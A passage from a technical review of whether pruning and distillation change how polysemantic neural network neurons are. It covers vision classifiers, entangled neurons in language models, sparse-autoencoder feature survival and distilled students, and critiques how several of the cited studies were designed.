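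The selected mask also preserved some of the original arrangement. After rewinding and retraining, the network recovered 53 percent of the dense network's codes on the same neurons, compared with 20 percent for a random mask. Bebchuk and Shavit limit their claims to small networks that compute logical formulas, and they do not count partial patterns, which may also affect a neuron's activation.

### Pruning and fine-tuning a finished model

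In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) used a procedure closer to ordinary compression, pruning individual weights from DeiT-III, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, and then fine-tuning the model without rewinding. The pruning method, Wanda, multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input and removes the weights with the smallest products. Zhang also fine-tuned an unpruned copy in the same way to separate the effect of pruning from that of further training.

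For each of 100 image classes, Zhang selected the 50 neurons in the last block with the largest estimated effect on the model's score for that class. The study then calculated the entropy H of each neuron's peak activation over all 1,000 classes, which is higher when the neuron responds to more of them. Because Zhang uses natural logarithms, the equivalent number of equally strong classes is e^H:

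| Model | Accuracy | Average entropy | Equivalent number of classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.7% | 3.23 | 25 |
| Fine-tuned without pruning | 81.6% | 3.40 | 30 |
| 70 percent of weights removed, fine-tuned | Within a few points of the original | 3.39 | 30 |
| 90 percent of weights removed, fine-tuned | 61.5% | 3.80 | 45 |

Neurons in the 70 percent pruned model responded to more classes than those in the original, but fine-tuning alone had the same effect in the control, so the increase cannot be attributed to pruning. At 90 percent pruning, neurons responded more broadly than in the control, but the model had also lost about 20 percentage points of accuracy.

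These numbers don't measure how polysemantic the neurons are, because classes are not features. A neuron that responds only to fur may be active for a hundred breeds of dog. Zhang also measured how well each neuron distinguished its class from the others. Compared with the control, removing 70 percent of the weights slightly improved this in DeiT-III but worsened it in an earlier model, DeiT-B. These opposite results are evidence against a general effect at that level of pruning.

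The circuits behind the model's decisions did not become simpler either. On average, a circuit that reproduced the original model's decisions about one class contained 15.0 percent of the model's nodes (neurons and other activations). After Wanda pruning, comparable circuits contained 15.6 to 15.9 percent. They had far fewer weights only because the whole model did. Zhang suggests that the sparse transformers of Gao and colleagues had smaller circuits because training organized their computation around sparse connections, which pruning a finished model can't do. Nobody has tested this by training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from the start.

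von Rad and Seuffert (2024), in *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, likewise found no clear effect in GoogLeNet, the classifier with the neuron for cats and cars. They removed weights, whole channels or input connections, and scored each unit by how visually similar its strongly activating images were to one another. The correlation between this score and the amount of pruning was only 0.09. But the score was also high in networks that pruning had reduced to guessing, with accuracy as low as 0.1 percent. A measure that barely distinguishes a working classifier from a broken one can't provide much evidence that pruning is harmless.

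### Heat maps and mixed concepts

Other studies report that light pruning makes a network easier to interpret and that heavy pruning makes it harder. In *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025) pruned a ResNet-18 that sorts photos into ten categories. They removed up to 70 percent of its weights, again with rewinding, and accuracy stayed between 83 and 86 percent.

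They first examined saliency maps, which are heat maps of the pixels that most influence a prediction. Pruning concentrated the maps on fewer pixels, mostly as the first 10 to 20 percent of weights were removed. To check whether the highlighted pixels mattered, they deleted those pixels and measured how much accuracy fell. By this test, one saliency method's maps were best at about 20 percent pruning, and another's at 50 to 70 percent.

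The study's more direct evidence on polysemanticity comes from a single category, parachutes. Suwal and colleagues cut the images into patches, recorded the network's activations for them and factored the activations into ten recurring patterns, or concepts. In the unpruned network, the most important concepts were easy to recognize, such as bright canopies against a blue sky, and they remained so after light pruning. From 30 percent pruning onward, concepts increasingly combined parachutes with water, folds of fabric or unrelated textures. At 70 percent, most concepts other than the top one were mixed or irrelevant.

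The researchers conclude that heavy pruning forces different visual patterns into fewer clusters of activations. That would be a kind of packing, but the evidence is weak. They judged the concepts by eye, and each concept was a combination of many neurons. They also fixed the number of concepts at ten, so a change in how activations varied could have made the method combine patterns it had previously separated. The result doesn't contradict the steady detector counts in ResNet-50 at similar levels of pruning, because a neuron can still match the same concept best while the combinations of neurons change.

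The benefits for saliency maps also depend on the network. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, measured how much of each map fell on the labeled object. Accuracy and map quality improved together at 15 percent pruning in ResNet-18 and at about 26 percent in ResNet-50, but no level of pruning improved both in one of their two vision transformers. A saliency map marks the pixels that influenced a whole prediction, so a better map doesn't show that any neuron responds to fewer features.

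Pruning may also change which concepts a classifier relies on. Ghosh and Batmanghelich (2023), in *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis with Explainability Methods*, trained a simple second classifier to predict bird species from concepts read from a network's activations. For the house sparrow, the three most important concepts were at first a gray breast, black upperparts and brown as the main color. With 23 percent of the weights left, they were a gray breast, a notched tail and a cone-shaped bill. By then the network had lost much of its accuracy, so the change may just reflect that loss. Zhang's results suggest also comparing such lists with those from an unpruned network that has had the same additional training.

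### Pruning for one meaning of one neuron

All these methods choose weights without regard to what they mean. But a researcher can instead choose the weights that serve one meaning of one neuron, with very different results. Take an invented neuron that responds to dogs through the inputs "fur" (weight 0.5) and "snout" (0.3), and to stripes through "parallel lines" (0.6) and "sharp edges" (0.4). Each input is 1 when its property is present and 0 otherwise. Removing two of the four weights can have any of these effects:

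| Version of the neuron | Response to dogs | Response to stripes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Two smallest weights removed | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Two weights that matter least for dogs removed | 0.8 | 0 |
| Two weights that matter least for stripes removed | 0 | 1.0 |

Magnitude pruning weakens both responses but leaves the neuron polysemantic. Pruning for dogs removes the same number of weights and leaves one meaning intact.

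Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, did this in AlexNet, with a neuron that responds to the faces of terriers and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. One of the scores they tested estimates how much removing a weight w would change the neuron's activation f on a chosen set of images:

S(w) = |w · ∂f/∂w|

They averaged such scores over each kernel, the small grid of weights that connects one channel to another, and removed the kernels with the lowest scores. They did not fine-tune the network, because they wanted to find computations it already performed. Across several networks, pruning by such scores preserved a neuron's activations better than pruning by weight size, since a large weight may matter to the network but not to that neuron.

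For the neuron with two meanings, the researchers used a closely related score based on activations. Pruning for terriers preserved the response to terriers long after the response to metal cylinders had changed, and pruning for cylinders did the reverse. The two sets of kernels overlapped heavily in the first layer, which detects simple patterns, and diverged after that. As a control, the researchers divided the same images into two random halves and pruned for each. Both halves produced nearly the same kernels, with no separation. The neuron therefore seems to combine two largely separate computations rather than detect a hidden property that terriers and cylinders share.

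But a neuron's computations can be separable even when its features are related. Hamblin and colleagues also divided a neuron that detects concentric circles into parts that respond to arcs at different angles. These parts shared less than a tenth of their kernels, yet most people would still say the neuron has one meaning.

The example of dogs and stripes comes from *Subnetworks and Superposition*, a student project at Brown University by Anand, Foster and Pandiarajan. They froze AlexNet's weights and learned a mask value between 0 and 1 for each one, gradually pushing the values toward either 0 or 1. Training rewarded masks that made the neuron distinguish dogs from other images and penalized keeping many weights. The neuron's activations for dogs and stripes overlapped at first but moved apart under the mask, which apparently kept only 3 to 7 percent of the weights. This is weaker evidence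 than the terrier experiment that the two computations already existed, because the training explicitly favored separation. Anand and colleagues also found that the masks sometimes changed the neuron's behavior on images outside the training set.

A third method, *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues), separates a neuron's meanings without removing any weights. For each of the 100 images that most activate a neuron, it calculates how much every neuron in the layer below contributes to that activation, then groups images with similar contributions. Each group becomes a "virtual" neuron. This split one ResNet-50 neuron into a virtual neuron for lipstick and another for boars. The real neuron is as polysemantic as before, but a researcher can tell which of its meanings an image activates.

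These experiments show that the objective used for pruning can matter more than the number of weights removed. Ordinary compression differs from them because the developer tries to preserve the performance of the whole classifier. If the classifier needs the neuron's responses to both dogs and stripes, a good compression method should keep the weights for both, which leaves the neuron polysemantic. Removing the stripe weights would make the neuron easier to understand but might make the classifier worse at recognizing zebras.

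A network generally needs more neurons to separate a neuron's two meanings and keep both. *DUNE* (2026) replaces a polysemantic neuron with one neuron per concept and divides the original weights among them, so that the new weights sum to the originals. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) replaces one channel with three: one for each of two concepts, and a third that lets the network recover the original activations.

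## Removing weights from language models

Removing weights from a language model damages a small share of its neurons much more than the rest. The researchers who found these neurons call them "entangled" and regard the entanglement as a manifestation of polysemanticity. If they are right, removing weights does the most damage to the most polysemantic neurons, and a simple measure of entanglement could show how pruning changes those neurons.

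### Neurons that are hard to prune

A neuron adds up its weighted inputs before it applies the activation function. Over a large sample of text, these sums usually follow something close to a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution. Sawmya, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distances, Neuronal Entanglement, and Sparsity*, found that a few neurons in the feed-forward layers of language models have very irregular distributions instead. To measure the irregularity, they rescale each neuron's sums to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, then calculate the Wasserstein distance from a Gaussian:

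W = ∫₀¹ |F⁻¹(z) − Φ⁻¹(z)| dz

F⁻¹(z) is the value below which a share z of the neuron's sums fall, and Φ⁻¹(z) is the same value for a Gaussian. W is therefore the average distance the sums would have to move for their distribution to become Gaussian. In Meta's Llama-2-7B, W was 0.050 for a randomly chosen neuron and 0.524 for an irregular one.

The irregular neurons also tend to give very different outputs for similar inputs. Sawmya and colleagues measure this with the "mapping difficulty", an average over pairs of inputs:

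MD = average of (|yᵢ − yⱼ| / N_y) / (‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ / N_x)

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are two lists of inputs to the neuron, and yᵢ and yⱼ are the resulting sums. N_x is the largest distance between any two input lists in the sample, and N_y is the median difference between sums. If two input lists are a tenth as far apart as the most distant pair, but their sums differ by twice the median, the pair contributes 2/0.1 = 20. Mapping difficulty and Wasserstein distance correlate strongly, so the researchers mostly use Wasserstein distance to find entangled neurons.

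To test how these neurons tolerate pruning, they used SparseGPT, which removes weights and adjusts the rest to change a layer's outputs on sample text as little as possible. They applied it to only 3 percent of the neurons in each feed-forward layer of Llama-3-8B. Pruning the most entangled 3 percent raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, far more than pruning a random 3 percent. It also did more harm than pruning the neurons with the largest weights or the most variable outputs. When the entangled neurons lost 95 percent or more of their weights, the model's performance on reasoning and mathematics collapsed, which did not happen with random neurons.

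Pruning methods do not automatically protect the most entangled neurons. Their weights are slightly smaller than average, and in one layer of Pythia-1.4B, SparseGPT removed 6 percent more of their weights than average. Protecting them deliberately did not help. When Sawmya and colleagues left the most entangled 3 percent of neurons in Llama-2-7B intact and pruned the others harder to reach the same overall sparsity, perplexity rose from 6.22 to 6.26 at 50 percent sparsity and from 33 to 40 at 80 percent.

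### Separate weights for different inputs

Sawmya and colleagues suspected that an entangled neuron needs many weights because it has to handle many kinds of input. Their experimental method, Sparse Expansion, gives it a different set of weights for each kind:

1. Sort a layer's inputs into clusters, typically 16, so that similar inputs are together.
2. Make one copy of the layer's weights for each cluster.
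3. Prune each copy with SparseGPT, using only the inputs from its cluster.
4. When the model runs, send each input to the copy for the nearest cluster.

All the copies start from the same trained weights and are not retrained. With 90 percent of the weights removed from each copy in Llama-2-7B, Sparse Expansion reproduced the randomly chosen neuron's outputs 18 percent better than ordinary SparseGPT, and the entangled neuron's outputs 77 percent better. It also improved the model as a whole, with a perplexity of 5.58 at 50 percent weight sparsity, compared with 5.71 for SparseGPT and 5.12 for the original model. The method is impractical for saving memory, however, because 16 half-empty copies contain eight times as many nonzero weights as the original layer.

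In one layer of Pythia-1.4B, 98 percent of the most entangled neurons had a lower Wasserstein distance within the clusters than before clustering, with a median fall of 42 percent. The researchers describe this as disentangling the neurons, but much of the fall could come from sorting the inputs. For example, if a neuron's sums are near 1 for French text and near 0 for most other text, giving French text its own cluster separates the two groups of sums. The distributions then look more regular even if the neuron only ever had one feature.

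Sawmya and colleagues also estimated how many "effective features" each cluster contained by counting the directions needed to account for 90 percent of the variation in its inputs. Clusters with more of these directions had a larger minimum error after pruning, which fits the idea that a neuron needs more weights to handle more features. However, the estimate can never exceed the number of input coordinates, so it can't be used to count features in superposition, which matter most for the packing argument.

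### Entangled does not mean polysemantic

The argument linking the two ideas is that when a network represents more features than it has dimensions, the features' directions have to become more alike, so some neurons need to separate similar inputs. But a neuron that separates similar inputs can still represent only one feature. For example, a neuron that detects only negation should give very different outputs for two sentences that are nearly identical except that one contains a negation.

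The Wasserstein distance can even rank neurons in the wrong order. A hypothetical neuron that responds to a single feature has a sum of 1 when the feature is present and 0 otherwise. If the feature is present on one input in ten, the neuron's Wasserstein distance is about 0.76. A second neuron adds up 100 independent features, each also present on one input in ten. Its distance is only about 0.1, because sums of many independent quantities approach a bell curve. The monosemantic neuron would therefore count as highly entangled, unlike the neuron with 100 features.

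Real neurons don't have such tidy inputs, and a neuron with two or three strong features can also have an irregular distribution. Sawmya and colleagues estimated how many bell curves it takes to describe each neuron's distribution, and found almost no relation between this number and how much the neuron gained from Sparse Expansion. One might expect a relation if each feature added its own hump to the distribution.

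Sawmya and colleagues treat all neurons as polysemantic to some degree and did not count the features of the entangled ones. A later paper by members of the same group, *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong, Ning and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes more clearly between the separation of similar inputs and superposition, in which several features share a neuron. It describes the first as "complementary" to the second.

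Their experiments suggest that entangled neurons are fairly specialized. Many modern language models use smooth activation functions, which let small negative values through where ReLU would replace them with zero. The researchers took the most entangled 1 percent of neurons in each layer and set only their negative sums to zero. This raised perplexity as much as doing the same to about the least entangled 35 percent of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, or 50 percent in Mistral 7B.

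Accuracy on tests of grammar fell sharply when the researchers changed the entangled neurons, but not when they changed the much larger group. On eight tests of reasoning and comprehension, Llama's average error rose by about 4 percentage points when they changed the entangled neurons and 11 when they changed the larger group. If entangled neurons had an especially wide mix of unrelated features, we would expect changing them to damage a wider range of abilities. This is only indirect evidence against such a mix, because grammar includes many features and the intervention left positive sums unchanged.

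The study also looked at a single entangled neuron in Pythia 1.4B. The word pairs that the neuron separated most were mainly grammatical, such as the preposition "for" and the article "the". In eight of the top ten pairs, both words produced negative sums of different sizes. Researchers who look only at the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly would miss this behavior and could miss a change in it after pruning.

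As a neuron loses more weights, its distribution tends to become more Gaussian, especially if it was irregular at first. If a more Gaussian distribution indicates lower polysemanticity, this would mean that pruning makes neurons less polysemantic. But the distribution may also become more Gaussian because the neuron has lost the weights it needed to detect its one feature.

### Pruning that preserves differences

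Researchers have used the discovery of entangled neurons to improve Wanda, the pruning method that Zhang applied to a vision transformer. Its score for the weight from input j to neuron i is

Sᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖

Wanda scores each weight by |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖ and removes those with the lowest scores. Wᵢⱼ is the weight, and ‖Xⱼ‖ is the overall size of input j on a sample of text (the square root of its sum of squares). If a neuron has a weight of 0.5 on an input whose typical size is 0.2, and a weight of 0.2 on an input whose typical size is 3, magnitude pruning would remove the 0.2 weight first because it is smaller. Wanda would remove the 0.5 weight first because it contributes only about 0.1 to the neuron's sum, while the other contributes 0.6. Wanda compares weights only within the same neuron, so every neuron loses the same share of its weights. It does not adjust the weights that remain.

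Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *The Sparsity Whisperer*, argue that pruning should preserve the differences between a neuron's outputs as well as their size. Their simplest method, Wisp, replaces the input size in Wanda's score with how much the input differs between randomly paired pieces of text. An input that is always 2 scores highly with Wanda but zero with Wisp, because removing it would shift all the neuron's sums by the same amount and leave their differences unchanged.

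A second version, Wisp+, finds the 0.5 percent of pairs that each neuron separates most relative to the distance between them. It then favors weights on the inputs that differ in those pairs. A third, Whisper, applies the general idea to SparseGPT. The researchers use these criteria only for the weights that feed into the feed-forward neurons, where entangled neurons are most common. With 65 percent of the weights removed from Llama 2 7B, the methods gave these perplexities:

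| Method | Adjusts remaining weights? | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 5.12 |
| Wanda | No | 18.81 |
| Wisp | No | 14.61 |
| Wisp+ | No | 13.17 |
| SparseGPT | Yes | 10.64 |
| Whisper | Yes | 9.46 |

At 50 percent weight sparsity, the gains were small. Wanda reached 6.31 and both versions of Wisp reached 6.25.

Wisp+ also preserved the mapping difficulty of entangled neurons best. Wisp preserved it only about as well as Wanda but still improved perplexity, so protecting these neurons can't fully explain the improvement. According to *The Sparsity Whisperer*, Wisp's score is nearly equivalent to measuring how much each input varies around its average. Some of the benefit may therefore come from ignoring the constant part of the inputs, which is unrelated to how many features a neuron has.

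### Do features survive pruning?

Sparse autoencoders allow a broader comparison because they extract features from a whole layer instead of singling out unusual neurons. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) pruned three small language models: Google's Gemma 3 1B and Gemma 2 2B, and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. They used two methods, Wanda and magnitude pruning with one threshold for the whole model. They removed 0 to 60 percent of the weights in Gemma 3, tested fewer sparsity levels in the other two models, and did not retrain the pruned models.

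For each version of a model, they trained three to five new SAEs on the residual stream at a middle layer. Each SAE had eight times as many features as the stream has dimensions, and kept the 64 strongest features for each token. A feature of the original model counted as surviving if it and a feature in the pruned model's SAE were each other's closest match, and the cosine between their directions was at least 0.7.

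The researchers also divided the original features into five equal groups by how often they were active. The table gives survival for all features and for the rarest and most common fifths:

| Model and pruning | Perplexity | All features | Rarest fifth | Most common fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, magnitude, 30% | 333 | 52.1% | 76.0% | 14.6% |
| Gemma 3, Wanda, 30% | 822 | 66.9% | 85.2% | 35.1% |
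| Gemma 3, Wanda, 50% | 34,020 | 30.6% | 65.2% | 0.6% |
| Gemma 2, magnitude, 30% | 2,359 | 21.3% | 26.5% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 2, Wanda, 30% | 489 | 79.4% | 86.7% | 55.0% |
| Llama, magnitude, 50% | 2,583 | 51.1% | 77.2% | 1.5% |
| Llama, Wanda, 50% | 53.1 | 71.1% | 91.3% | 22.9% |

More features survived Wanda than magnitude pruning at the same weight sparsity. In Gemma 3, 83.9 percent of features survived when Wanda removed 20 percent of the weights, and 17.3 percent survived when it removed 60 percent. With magnitude pruning, the figures were 73.2 and 1.2 percent.

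Borobia and colleagues were most struck by the survival of rare features. In 11 of 17 comparisons, survival fell at every step from the rarest group to the most common. With five groups, a perfect ordering in either direction would occur by chance only one time in 60, so the pattern is clearly real. The researchers suggest that common features are vulnerable because they depend on weights that many other features also use, while rare features rely on more specific weights. They conclude that pruning destroys generic features and preserves specialized ones.

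### Perplexities that do not fit

Some of the pruned models were so badly damaged that the survival of their features means little. At a perplexity of 34,020, a model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing at random among 34,020 tokens. Before pruning, perplexity was 64.2 for Gemma 3, 410 for Gemma 2 and 17.7 for Llama. The researchers acknowledge that Gemma 2's figure is abnormally high and suggest that their short passages of 256 tokens may partly explain it.

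The results for Gemma 3 also contradict the paper's statement that Wanda consistently outperformed magnitude pruning. At 20 percent weight sparsity, perplexity was 286 with Wanda and 93.8 with magnitude pruning. Wanda was also worse at 30 and 40 percent, and better only at 50 and 60 percent, where both methods left the model nearly useless. In *The Sparsity Whisperer*, Wanda gave a lower perplexity than magnitude pruning in every Llama model at every level of weight sparsity in the main comparison. The margin was sometimes small, but at 50 percent in Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity was 8.76 with Wanda and 150.9 with magnitude pruning.

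Something may have gone wrong when Borobia and colleagues pruned Gemma 3 with Wanda or measured the result. If the figures are correct, feature survival is a poor guide to how well a model works, because at 20 and 30 percent sparsity the version with more surviving features predicted text worse. The Llama results are the most credible, since the original model's perplexity is reasonable and Wanda raised it only to 20.9 at 30 percent weight sparsity. In that pruned model, 95.7 percent of the rarest features and 56.5 percent of the most common ones survived.

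### Rare features may survive because of shared starting weights

Two SAEs trained on the same model from different random seeds shared only 1.1 to 3.9 percent of their features by the study's criterion. Feature survival between the original and pruned models was often above 50 percent. Borobia and colleagues take this gap as evidence that survival reflects the effects of pruning and not the randomness of SAE training.

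But the comparison between models uses seed 0 as its reference. If the SAEs for the original and pruned models both had this seed, they probably had the same starting weights. A feature whose direction barely changed during training would then match its counterpart in the other SAE, regardless of how pruning had affected the model. Rare features are the most likely to stay close to their starting directions, because an SAE that keeps only the 64 strongest features adjusts a feature mainly on inputs where it is active. This could produce the pattern that the study found. The paper does not address this possibility, which is an inference from the study's design rather than an established flaw.

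A simple calculation shows how much movement the threshold allows. Suppose a feature starts in direction u, of length 1, and training adds a change of length a in each SAE. In a space with more than a thousand dimensions, unrelated changes are nearly at right angles to u and to each other. The cosine between the two trained directions is then about

1 / (1 + a²)

The cosine is at least 0.7 as long as a is at most about 0.65, so training could move both copies by nearly two-thirds of their original length, in unrelated directions, and the feature would still count as surviving. With different seeds, the starting directions are unrelated too, so the same two features would have a cosine near 0.

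Several other results make this explanation plausible:

- *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary SAEs with versions whose decoder directions stay close to their random starting values. These versions reconstructed activations about as well, and sometimes better. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that an SAE's directions have moved far.
- In the GPT-2 experiments of Gerasimov and colleagues, features that reappeared across different seeds were *more* common than those that did not. The reverse pattern in the pruning study would make sense if rare features matched because of a shared seed.
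- In Gemma 3 with half of its weights removed by Wanda, 65.2 percent of the rarest features supposedly survived although the model could hardly predict text. Features that still resembled their random starting directions would survive even this.

The SAEs also had little training data. Borobia and colleagues used activations from 1.5 million tokens, in which a feature active on one token in 100,000 would occur about 15 times. Training went through these activations repeatedly, but the SAEs still had few distinct examples from which to learn a rare feature.

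Shared starting weights can't easily explain all of these results. In Llama, more than half of the most common features survived when Wanda removed 30 percent of the weights, even though training must have adjusted these features many times. Shared starting weights also can't easily explain Wanda's advantage over magnitude pruning, because the SAEs for both pruned models would have had the same ones. The advantage probably reflects a difference in how much the two methods change the activations.

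The researchers could test this explanation with SAEs they already have. They would match the original model's seed-0 SAE with the pruned model's seed-1 SAE, then compare the result with a match between the original model's seed-0 and seed-1 SAEs. If rare features no longer survived better than common ones, the shared seed would be the likely cause. Measuring how far each feature moved from its starting direction would be a more direct test.

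### Using the original model's SAEs after pruning

Applying one fixed SAE to both models avoids the problem of random seeds. Borobia and colleagues did this with SAEs that Google had published for the original Gemma models. They measured the share of the variation in the activations that each SAE failed to reconstruct:

| Version | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.1% | 26.7% |
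| Magnitude, 30% | 2.4% | 36.9% |
| Wanda, 30% | 1.6% | 28.3% |
| Magnitude, 50% | 7.7% | 53.3% |
| Wanda, 50% | 2.4% | 37.3% |

They conclude that existing SAEs remain usable on models pruned with Wanda, at least at moderate levels of pruning. An earlier paper, *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025), likewise reports that SAEs trained on the original model can interpret the compressed one, though slightly less well than SAEs trained on the compressed model. It also found that pruning the original SAE worked about as well as training a new one on the pruned model.

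Low reconstruction error does not guarantee that the features still mean the same thing. The published SAE missed only 2.4 percent of the variation in the version of Gemma 3 whose perplexity was 34,020, possibly because a few coordinates with very large values dominate the measurement and an SAE can score well by reconstructing those. The SAEs that Borobia and colleagues trained, which rescale every coordinate to the same variance, missed 36.7 percent in the original Gemma 3 but only 24.1 percent in the version with 60 percent of the weights removed by Wanda. The researchers suggest that pruning simplified the activations, but the activations may have been easier to reconstruct because the model had lost so much information.

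Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, explain why a fixed SAE should work better after Wanda than after magnitude pruning. If pruning changes a layer's weights by ΔW, it changes the output for an input x by ΔWx. The average squared size of this change is the "perturbation energy":

ε² = E[‖ΔWx‖²]

One paper proves that the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has an upper bound that rises with ε². Magnitude pruning is designed to keep the weight change ΔW small, but it ignores the inputs. Wanda accounts for the size of each input, and SparseGPT also accounts for how inputs vary together.

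For example, suppose two inputs are always equal to 1 and have weights of 0.3 and −0.3. Removing both weights leaves the output unchanged, so the perturbation energy is 0. Wanda treats the two inputs separately and would estimate it as 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18.

Gupte and colleagues removed up to half of the weights from four models of up to 9 billion parameters, then tested the pruned models with SAEs trained on the original versions. Magnitude pruning harmed the SAEs most, as the theory predicts. Middle layers were more sensitive than early or late ones with every pruning method. The survival figures for Gemma and Llama come from middle layers, so they may overstate the damage to these models as a whole.

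They evaluate more than reconstruction because an average can hide individual failures. They note that the overall score can be 0.99 even when 5 percent of features behave incorrectly. One test checks whether a feature for words that begin with a certain letter still activates on those words, or whether an unrelated feature has taken over. Such tests come closer to measuring whether a feature keeps its meaning, but they assess the SAE's features, not the model's neurons.

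### Does survival predict importance?

Borobia and colleagues tested whether the features that survive pruning are the ones that matter most to the model. They compared the 100 features with the best matches in the pruned model's SAE to the 100 with the worst. They removed one feature at a time from the SAE's reconstruction, put the result back into the model and measured the change in the model's predictions using KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predictions are identical and rises as they diverge.

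Features with good matches and features with poor ones had almost the same effect. In the original Gemma 3, their average divergences were 0.695 and 0.696, respectively. The largest difference in any of the three models, before or after pruning, was 1.2 percent. The researchers conclude that a feature's survival does not predict its causal importance.

The test may not have been sensitive enough to detect a difference. By the paper's description, it compares the model's original predictions with its predictions after the SAE's reconstruction, minus one feature, replaces the activations. These SAEs missed about 36 to 41 percent of the variation in the original models, so the reconstruction error could easily hide the effect of removing one feature. Suppose the reconstruction alone causes a divergence of 0.69, and removing a feature adds 0.005 in one group and 0.010 in the other. The second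 group would be twice as important as the first, but the totals, 0.695 and 0.700, would differ by less than 1 percent.

Many features are also inactive on most tokens, and removing an inactive feature changes nothing. A better test would compare the full reconstruction with one that omits a single feature, using only text where that feature is active. Until someone does this, the result is better evidence that the test is weak than that surviving and lost features are equally important.

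### The neurons behind the SAE features

None of these SAE results give the number of features per neuron, because the SAEs read the residual stream. Feed-forward neurons write to this stream, but different neurons can write exactly the same thing. Suppose that one neuron responds to cats and adds direction c to the stream, while another responds to cars and adds direction r. Two polysemantic neurons could replace them. One would compute "cat plus car" and write (c + r)/2, and the other would compute "cat minus car" and write (c − r)/2. With suitable biases to keep both neurons active, the total is the same as before:

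(cat + car)(c + r)/2 + (cat − car)(c − r)/2 = cat · c + car · r

An SAE on the residual stream would find the same two features in both cases, so survival would be 100 percent even though the number of features per neuron had doubled.

We can't infer how many features a neuron still responds to after pruning from the number of weights removed, because each of its inputs is already a mixture of features. A feed-forward neuron in Gemma 2 2B still takes input from 1,152 coordinates of the residual stream after Wanda removes half of its input weights. To find out how many features the neuron keeps, researchers would have to analyze its own activations before and after pruning, using SAEs or labeled text.

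## Distilling a network into a smaller student

A pruned network keeps some of its original neurons, so researchers can examine the same neuron before and after pruning. Distillation usually doesn't allow this comparison, because the student learns its own neurons while being trained to produce outputs like the teacher's. Some methods also train the student to match the outputs of chosen teacher layers, but this doesn't determine which features each student neuron responds to.

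A student can be smaller than its teacher by having fewer layers or narrower ones. The packing argument is about narrower layers, where more features may have to share each neuron. Many experiments use shallower students, and some use students as large as their teachers. These experiments can show what a teacher adds to training, but they show little about the effect of shrinking.

### Image classifiers with and without a teacher

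Han and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet-18 on ImageNet in several ways. They then used network dissection to count the concept detectors among the 512 units in its last group of layers. The figures are averages over three runs:

| Training | Concept detectors | Object detectors | Scene detectors | Unique detectors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 275 | 146 | 41 | 162 | 69.9% |
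| Label smoothing | 219 | 107 | 45 | 153 | 70.1% |
| Distilled from ResNet-34 | 312 | 155 | 74 | 166 | 70.8% |
| Distilled from another ResNet-18 | 316 | 173 | 46 | 169 | 70.6% |

Label smoothing takes a little probability from the correct class and spreads it evenly over all 1,000 classes. Like distillation, it softens the hard label, but only a teacher's target shows which classes are alike. For a picture of a border collie, a teacher gives more probability to other dog breeds than it gives to seat belts. Han and colleagues argue that the student therefore learns what dogs have in common, and that its units respond to more of the dog. A unit that covers more of the dog overlaps better with the labeled region, so it is more likely to pass the threshold for a detector. Label smoothing has the opposite effect because it gives seat belts as much probability as other dog breeds.

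Higher temperatures make the similarities between classes easier to see, and they usually produced more detectors. In one series of students, the count rose from 277 at a temperature of 1 to 343 at a temperature of 16. The student at temperature 1 was the most accurate in the series but had barely more detectors than the network trained without a teacher, so higher accuracy alone does not explain the extra detectors.

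If students learn to cover whole objects, most of their new detectors should be for objects, but this was true only with a ResNet-18 teacher. With a ResNet-34 teacher, the number of object detectors rose by only 9, while the number of scene detectors rose by 33. Han and colleagues suggest that the units' active regions had spread beyond the object into the background.

The baseline is also a ResNet-18, trained without a teacher, so these results don't measure the effect of shrinking a network. The largest count came from a teacher the same size as the student. ResNet-34 is larger than ResNet-18 only in depth, with the same number of channels in each group of layers.

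Some of the additional results come closer to a test of width, because ResNet-50 has 2,048 units in its last group of layers and ResNet-34 has 512. When trained with labels only, about 49 percent of the units in ResNet-50 and 52 percent in ResNet-34 were detectors. With a ResNet-50 teacher, the shares were 58 and 64 percent. The teacher made more difference than the width, although the two networks also differ in how their layers are built. These counts don't measure the number of features per neuron, because network dissection keeps only the best-matching concept for each unit.

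The size of the gain also varies suspiciously. In EfficientNet-B2, another image classifier, a teacher with the same architecture raised the count from 129 to 882. Class similarity alone is unlikely to explain a nearly sevenfold increase, so the network without a teacher may have trained poorly.

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Knowledge Distillation by Quantifying the Knowledge*, reported that distilled networks encode more visual concepts than the same architecture trained on raw data. They define a concept as an image region about which the network retains much more information than about the background. A higher count means that the network uses more of the image, but the count doesn't measure what individual neurons respond to.

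### Heat maps of distilled classifiers

Other measures of interpretability can get worse with distillation. Czufarow and Babin (2026), in *Transferring Visual Explanations*, distilled the image classifier ResNet-152 into ResNet-34 with five combinations of temperature and weight on the teacher's outputs. They made heat maps of the pixels behind each prediction and measured what share of the heat fell on the labeled object. For their more detailed kind of map, this share was 0.203 without distillation and ranged from 0.161 to 0.186 across the five distillation settings.

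A second score for the same maps measures how many of the highest-valued pixels lie on the object. It rose in two settings where either the temperature or the weight given to the teacher was low. The student that relied most on its teacher did worst on every measure and also lost accuracy.

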